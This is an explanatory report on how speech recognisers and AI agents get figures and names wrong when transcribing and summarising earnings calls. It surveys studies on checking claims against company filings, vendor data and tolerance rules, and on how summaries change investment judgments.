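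Some recognisers write digits directly. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), a version of Whisper produced amounts such as "$1.2.211", which no search could match reliably. Errors are more dangerous when the wrong number looks normal. *SpeakPay* (2026) trained Whisper on Nepali financial speech and found that it sometimes added or dropped a zero, writing 5000 as 50000 or 650000 as 65000. In 25 of the 60 test recordings, it got exactly one number wrong. Nepali has much less training data than English, so recognisers probably make this mistake less often on US earnings calls.

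*Dual-Form ASR* (2026), a study of Chinese speech, points out that a separate conversion program can't repair a mishearing, because the recogniser has already made the error. In the dividend example, the program correctly converts "fifty cents" to $0.50. It can also convert words that should stay as they are, including names and approximate quantities. If it writes the retailer Five Below as "5 Below", a strict search for the company's name will raise a false alarm.

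### Confidence scores

Many speech recognisers can give a confidence score for each word, based on the probability the model assigns to it. For the dividend, a recogniser might give "fifty" a probability of 55% and "fifteen" 40%. The transcript shows only "fifty", but a program that also receives the score could flag that passage for an editor to listen to. Checking only the uncertain numbers would take much less time than replaying the whole call.

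The method misses an error if the recogniser gives it a high confidence score. It also misses a manager's slip of the tongue, since a clearly spoken wrong number should get a high score. None of the earnings-call tests described above measured how often wrong amounts get low scores, so the benefit is uncertain.

### Lists of expected names

Before a call, a developer can give the speech recogniser a list of the names of the call's speakers, analysts and products. Durmus, Cen and colleagues tested this in *Contextual Earnings-22* (2026) on 630 clips of 15 seconds each. All six systems recognised names better with a list, including the five not built by Argmax, the researchers' employer.

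A list can also introduce errors. In one clip, a speaker greeted a manager named Johan. Without a list, Argmax's system wrote "Yoran", a misspelling that a reader might recognise. With the list, it wrote "Julien", the name of another person on the call. Long lists with many names not spoken in the clip caused more insertions of this kind.

In another clip, about the internet company Sify, Whisper correctly transcribed increases of 6% and 11% without a list, but when given one it left out both figures and repeated "Sify" more than a dozen times. A search of that second transcript for the summary's numbers would flag a summary that reported the increases correctly.

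Kumar and Sachdeva instead used a list of names after transcription. GPT-4o proposed corrections to Whisper's text, and a program allowed only replacements from the list, which had 1,013 names. The error rate for names fell from 15.9% to 9.6%. The list included every name that was scored, but a list made before a call would probably miss some. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, the full list reduced name errors by 28%, but a quarter of the list reduced them by only 8%.

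Such lists help little with figures. *OSynth* (2026), a study of meeting transcripts, found that background material helped more with names than with numbers because it contained few numbers.

### A second transcript

Two speech recognisers may make different mistakes, so comparing their transcripts can expose an error. If one transcript gives the dividend as $0.15 and the other as $0.50, an editor knows which passage to play back.

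The transcripts need to come from different recognisers. Kumar and Sachdeva first made five transcripts with Whisper, varying its random choices, and merged them by majority vote before correcting the names. The error rate for names was 9.6%, the same as with one transcript and the list. When they used one transcript from each of the five recognisers in the table, the rate fell to 7.4%. Part of that improvement may be because two of the other recognisers had lower error rates for names than Whisper before correction.

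The study did not test the method on amounts, and its program could not correct them because it allowed only names as replacements. Different speech recognisers may also make the same mistake if a poor phone line blurs the end of "fifteen".

A person can make the second transcript, but people mishear names too. Durmus and colleagues checked human-made transcripts of clips from Earnings-22 against the audio and corrected words in 29.5% of the transcripts. One transcript had "Panto" where the speaker said "Mark", and "BRI Benelexa" for the firm BRI Danareksa. The researchers had chosen clips that contained names, so the share is probably higher than it would be for ordinary passages.

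### The earnings release

Comparing the summary with the company's earnings release can expose both a mishearing and a slip of the tongue. If Northfield's release lists the dividend as $0.15, the $0.50 in the summary is wrong or at least needs an explanation. The comparison works only for figures in the release, and managers give some figures only when an analyst asks.

A mismatch also doesn't show which document is right. In Lyft's case, the release was wrong, so a program that always used the release's number would have replaced the CFO's correct figure with an error.

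## Checking each claim against the company's official documents

Software can split a text into claims and check each one against the company's filings and earnings releases. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) did this for 1,440 texts by four AI agents. The documents contradicted fewer than 2% of the claims, yet 37% to 41% of each agent's texts contained at least one such claim.

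The texts were investment memos, not summaries of earnings calls. A memo draws on several documents and makes about 50 or 60 claims, more than a short call summary does. The error rates therefore don't apply directly to call summaries, though the check would work in much the same way.

### The memos and their sources

An agent here is a language model plus the software that gives it documents and instructions. The four agents were Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-flash. Each wrote one memo per quarter on each of 30 large companies, including Apple, JPMorgan Chase and Home Depot, for the 12 quarters from 2023 to 2025.

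For every memo, the agent received the company's quarterly or annual report, its earnings release and, where available, presentations and call transcripts. It was not allowed to use any other information. If figures conflicted, the agent had to prefer the filings and releases, and if a figure was missing, it had to write that the company had not disclosed it. Each memo had to be 900 to 1,200 words long and include a table of key figures.

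The memos were checked against the same documents they were written from. A call summary would be written from the transcript but checked against the company's official documents.

### From a claim to a label

The check has four steps:

1. **Extract.** A program splits the memo's sentences and table rows into separate claims and records details such as the measure, value and period. It found 77,272 claims in all.
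2. **Choose a method.** The program looks up a current figure in the official documents, recalculates a growth rate, and searches the text for support for an explanation. It looks for forecasts in the company's published guidance.
3. **Align.** Before using a piece of evidence, the program checks that it has the same company, period, measure, accounting basis and unit as the claim. It also checks which part of the business the figure covers and which version of the document it comes from.
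4. **Label.** The program compares the claim with the aligned evidence and gives it one of five labels.

The labels are:

- **Verified:** the evidence supports the claim.
- **Partially verified:** the evidence supports the main point, but not every figure or detail.
- **Unverified:** the claim is factual, but the program can't settle it from the documents.
- **Not applicable:** the claim is an opinion or a disclaimer.
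- **Refuted:** aligned evidence directly contradicts an important part of the claim.

A number search lacks alignment. The table applies the rules to three lines of the Northfield example, assuming the company's release contains the same figures as the transcript. The labels follow from the rules rather than from a test.

| Line | Aligned evidence | Comparison | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: Adjusted EPS was $1.04. | Adjusted diluted EPS of $1.21 for the second quarter | $1.04 is not $1.21 | Refuted |
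| C: Northfield expects third-quarter adjusted EPS of $4.80 to $5.00. | None, because the forecast is for the full year | None possible | Unverified |
| E: Revenue rose by $36 million. | Revenue of $412.6 million and $382.0 million | 412.6 − 382.0 = 30.6 | Refuted |

Line B, which passes a number search, fails here because the program checks the accounting basis. A correct version of line E would pass.

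The wrong forecast in line C would not count toward the error rate unless Northfield had also published a forecast for the third quarter. Under the rules, a figure for a different period counts as a lack of evidence rather than a contradiction, and Luo and colleagues count only refuted claims as errors. To catch such mistakes, an editor would also have to read the unverified claims, which averaged three to five per memo.

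### Error rates per claim and per memo

A low error rate per claim can still leave many memos with an error. If each claim has the same probability *p* of being refuted, and the claims are independent, the probability that a memo with *n* claims contains at least one refuted claim is:

> 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For Codex, *p* is 1.77% and *n* averages 63.2, so the formula gives 1 − 0.9823<sup>63.2</sup>, or about 68%. Luo and colleagues give the formula but do not use it for predictions, because errors may cluster. The table compares the formula's results with the actual shares.

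| Agent | Claims per memo | Claims refuted | Memos with a refuted claim, if independent | Memos with a refuted claim, observed | Refuted claims per affected memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 63.2 | 1.77% | 68% | 36.9% | 3.02 |
| Claude | 49.8 | 1.28% | 47% | 40.6% | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek | 48.4 | 1.17% | 43% | 40.3% | 1.41 |
| Qwen | 53.3 | 1.19% | 47% | 41.1% | 1.54 |

The formula comes fairly close to the observed share for Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, but predicts almost twice the observed share for Codex because Codex's errors cluster in fewer memos. Twenty-five of Codex's 360 memos had six or more refuted claims each, so together they contained at least 150 of its 402 refuted claims.

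Because refuted claims cluster, a randomly chosen Codex memo is more likely to be free of them than the formula suggests. But the memos that do contain refuted claims have more of them, three on average. A reader who finds one wrong claim in a Codex memo has good reason to check the rest.

Codex had the highest error rate per claim but the lowest per memo, so which agent looks worst depends on the measure. The differences per memo are small enough to be chance. More expensive memos weren't much more accurate by the per-memo measure either. The researchers estimate that a memo cost about $1.51 to generate with Codex and four cents with Qwen.

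The rates per claim include opinions and disclaimers, which can't be refuted. Without these claims, which are labelled "not applicable", the range rises from 1.2–1.8% to 1.3–2.2%.

A short summary would be less likely to contain an error because it makes fewer claims. With ten claims and an error rate of 1.2%, the formula gives an 11% chance of at least one refuted claim. This is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that the memos' error rate applies to call summaries.

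### Wrong values and false "not disclosed" statements

Most refuted claims gave a wrong value. Codex also often stated that a company had not disclosed a figure that was in the documents.

| Kind of error | Codex | Claude | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 245 | 180 | 179 | 170 |
| Wrong growth calculation | 25 | 49 | 25 | 56 |
| False "not disclosed" | 132 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 402 | 229 | 204 | 228 |

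Without the false "not disclosed" statements, Codex's error rate would be 1.2%, about the same as the other agents'. These statements also help explain the clustering, because an agent that overlooks a figure may report it as undisclosed in several places.

In three sections of a memo on Home Depot's fourth quarter of 2024, Codex reported that comparable sales growth was not disclosed, although the earnings release gave an increase of 0.8%. This figure measures sales growth at a retailer's established locations and leaves out most of the effect of new stores and recent acquisitions. The memo did report a 14.1% rise in total sales. A reader who saw only that figure could think sales at existing stores were growing quickly.

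To catch a false "not disclosed", the program has to look for the missing figure in the official documents.

Recomputing a change from the figures in a memo's own table refuted at most one claim per agent, fewer than the number of growth errors might suggest. This check misses errors when the table's figures are wrong but consistent with each other. Nearly all the other refutations came from comparing claims with official figures or text.

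An investment practitioner also read some of the memos closely and found four recurring patterns:

- **Time:** the memo describes something that happened outside the reporting period.
- **Unit:** the memo gives a figure the wrong size or sign.
- **Context:** the agent takes a figure from the wrong place in the right document, such as the next row of a guidance table.
- **Concept:** the agent confuses two measures, such as operating cash flow and free cash flow.

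The patterns can overlap, and the practitioner did not count them or read any of Qwen's memos. The program often marks time errors as unverified because the documents for one quarter rarely contradict a statement about a later one. It also refuted no claims by checking them against companies' guidance, although the agents did make errors in reporting guidance. The practitioner's examples include swapped rows in a guidance table.

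### Mistakes in the Home Depot check

Luo and colleagues published the labels for all 47 claims in the Home Depot memo. Seven claims were refuted, including the three about comparable sales. Some of the other labels show that the program can miss a wrong period even though it is supposed to check for one.

Under the heading "Latest Quarter Performance", the memo gives sales of building materials as $52.8 billion. Home Depot's total sales for the quarter were only $39.7 billion, so the larger figure must be for the full year. The program labelled the claim partially verified. Only the heading mentioned the quarter, and the extracted claim left it out, so the program may have lost the period in the first step.

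The memo's table also lists operating cash flow of $19.8 billion beside the quarterly figures, and the program labelled it verified. This is almost certainly a full-year figure too, because it is half the quarter's sales and more than six times its profit.

The memo also claimed that "no listed driver declined year over year", although it had just reported a 0.3% fall in decor sales. The program labelled this claim partially verified as well. Comparing the memo's sentences with each other would have exposed the contradiction without any official document.

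The program was also inconsistent about sales per square foot. It labelled two sentences containing the memo's figure of $556.90 as refuted, but labelled the table row with the same figure as partially verified.

The program could refute a claim correctly even after matching it to the wrong measure. For one of the claims about comparable sales, its record lists net sales as the measure it found, although the sentence it retrieved also gives the 0.8%. A program that confuses the two measures could refute a true statement that a company had not disclosed its comparable sales.

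One memo can't show how common these mistakes are, but Luo and colleagues acknowledge similar failures elsewhere, including a quarterly figure that the program checked against full-year evidence.

### What the human audit covered

Human reviewers checked 200 claims that the program had marked as refuted, 50 from each agent, and agreed with it on 188 (94%). Most disagreements were about the time period, the definition of a measure, or evidence that was relevant but did not contradict the claim.

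False refutations don't explain the main result. Even if 6% of all refutations were wrong and each was the only refutation in its memo, the share of memos with a refuted claim would fall by at most seven percentage points for Codex and four for the others.

Missed errors are a bigger uncertainty. The researchers sampled 500 verified claims, and a program picked out 22 for closer inspection. People reviewed those 22 and 120 of the others, but the preprint has placeholders such as "[Y2]" where the results should be, so the share of verified claims that are actually wrong is unknown.

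The missing number matters because the program verified 33,878 claims and refuted 1,063. If 3% of the verified claims were wrong, the number of errors would nearly double. The partially verified claims, which made up 27% to 42% of each agent's total, could contain more errors.

A separate audit of 500 extracted claims found that all of them kept the memo's meaning and 96% began and ended in the right place. Because the audit covered only claims the program had extracted, it does not show how many the program missed.

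### Comparing extracted figures with a data vendor's

Figures can also be checked against data from companies that sell financial data. In *Fast Numbers, Slow Language*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini extract EPS and revenue from news articles about earnings, not from call transcripts. They compared the results with values from the vendor EODHD. Their collection covers 5,428 earnings announcements by US companies from 2022 to 2025.

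For EPS, the extracted and vendor values had a rank correlation of at least 0.989 in every share index examined. A correlation of 1 would mean that both sets ranked the companies in the same order. The two sets also agreed more than 90% of the time on whether a company had beaten or missed analysts' expectations. Extraction failed in fewer than 2% of cases, typically because of scaling mistakes such as confusing revenue per share with total revenue.

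These results suggest that a small model can usually find the main figures in a news article. But a rank correlation is a poor measure of small errors. If every extracted EPS were 10% too low, the companies would still be in the same order and the correlation would still be 1.

A more practical test is whether the extracted and vendor figures both beat expectations or both miss them. If analysts had expected Northfield to report adjusted EPS of $1.15, its actual $1.21 would be a beat, but the $1.04 in line B would be a miss. Up to one in ten comparisons still disagree, but these may not all be extraction errors. A one-cent difference can turn a beat into a miss, and the vendor's figure may be wrong or calculated on another basis.

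Yu and colleagues also simulated trades based on how far EPS and revenue differed from expectations. The trades returned 39.9% over 2024 and 2025 with the extracted figures and 64.5% with the vendor's. The vendor's figures also led to more trades, so accuracy may not explain the whole difference. The vendor's figures arrive too late for trading within minutes of an announcement, but a publisher could still use them to check a summary later.

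### How much difference to allow

Checking claims against official figures requires a rule for how large a difference to allow. Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep FinResearch Bench*, allowed a difference of 1% when they checked reports by professional analysts at two firms. GPT-5.2 extracted the claims, searched the web for evidence, and classed 4.7% of the first firm's claims and 2.3% of the second's as errors.

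The researchers looked at some of the first firm's supposed errors and found that most were due to rounding or conflicting evidence. They give two examples of human figures that failed the check:

| Claim | Analyst's figure | Figure found by the model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price Johnson & Johnson paid for Momenta | $6 billion | $6.5 billion | 7.7% |
| CVS operating income, 2023 | $14,599 million | $13,743 million | 6.2% |

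Loosening the rule to accept both figures would require a tolerance of about 8%, which is far too high for EPS.

Definitions may matter more than the allowance. A company's price can include or exclude its cash, and operating income can be GAAP or adjusted. If the analysts used a different definition from the official document, the program should convert one figure to the other's definition before comparing them.

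Haque and colleagues also tested reports by four AI research tools from 2025. In reports modelled on the first firm's, between 11% and 34% of claims counted as hallucinations, far above the refutation rates for the memos. But the two studies counted different things. Haque and colleagues compared each claim with the web page the tool had cited, so a true claim with the wrong citation could count as a hallucination. One such claim gave the number of Amazon's shares, which other evidence supported but the cited page did not mention.

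### Whether a summary changes investment advice

A summary can match every official figure and still lead an investor to a different decision. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 297 earnings calls that large US companies held in 2025 and on 300 management discussions from quarterly reports.

In the basic test, GPT-5.4 mini reduced each document to 20 bullet points, which for a call meant less than 5% of its length. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then judged from the summary how the company's shares would be affected over the next quarter. They chose between "bear" (a loss of more than 5%), "bull" (a gain of more than 5%) and "neutral", roughly equivalent to sell, buy and hold. They did the same with the original document, and the researchers counted how often the two answers differed.

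A model can change its answer even when it reads the same text twice. The first row of the table shows how often this happened, as a baseline, and the other rows show how often the answer changed after a summary.

| Text given to the judging models | Earnings calls | Management discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Original document, read again | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Basic summary | 24.9% | 31.5% |
| Summary from a prompt that asks for context | 22.1% | 21.2% |
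| Better of two summaries, chosen by an agent | 19.9% | 19.5% |

For calls, the basic summary changed the answer about 19 percentage points more often than a second reading did. *Flippin’ heck* (Klement, 2026) gives a higher baseline for calls, about 9%, but for Gemini alone, while the 5.7% is an average for both models. With Klement's baseline, the increase for Gemini would still be about 15 points.

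The study counted small changes, such as from neutral to bull, although Klement describes the changes as flips between buy and sell. The results therefore don't show that a quarter of the summaries reversed the advice. A change isn't necessarily a mistake, because the answer based on the full document could be wrong. The study involved no human investors.

Lee and colleagues did not count the wrong figures or names in the summaries, so some of the changed answers may have come from these errors rather than from omissions. To test whether missing context played a part, they took summaries that had changed the answer and added omitted facts such as comparisons and warnings. For earnings calls, this restored the original answer in 33% of cases, while adding the same number of random or routine facts restored it in 19% to 27%.

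Missing context therefore seems to explain some of the changes, but for calls the difference between adding context and adding other facts was modest. Adding the missing context failed to restore two-thirds of the answers. The evidence was clearer for management discussions, where context restored 37% of the answers and other facts restored 16% to 19%.

The agent in the table's last row received two summaries by different models. It searched the original document for the points on which they disagreed and chose the summary that the document supported better. For earnings calls, the improvement over the basic summary was statistically significant when Gemini judged the summaries, but not when Claude did.

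LeCompte reports in *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text* that a study by Grieser, Cookson and colleagues treats omission and injection (adding content) as separate errors. The study covers summaries that four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, wrote of earnings calls and the risk sections of annual reports.

The two kinds of error can be hard to tell apart. On a Lockheed Martin call, managers described Golden Dome, a planned US missile defence system, as an opportunity they could not yet quantify. One summary left out that caution and called munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside". This was an omission, but the summary also made a stronger claim than the managers had. Gemini answered "neutral" after reading the full call but "bull" after reading the summary.
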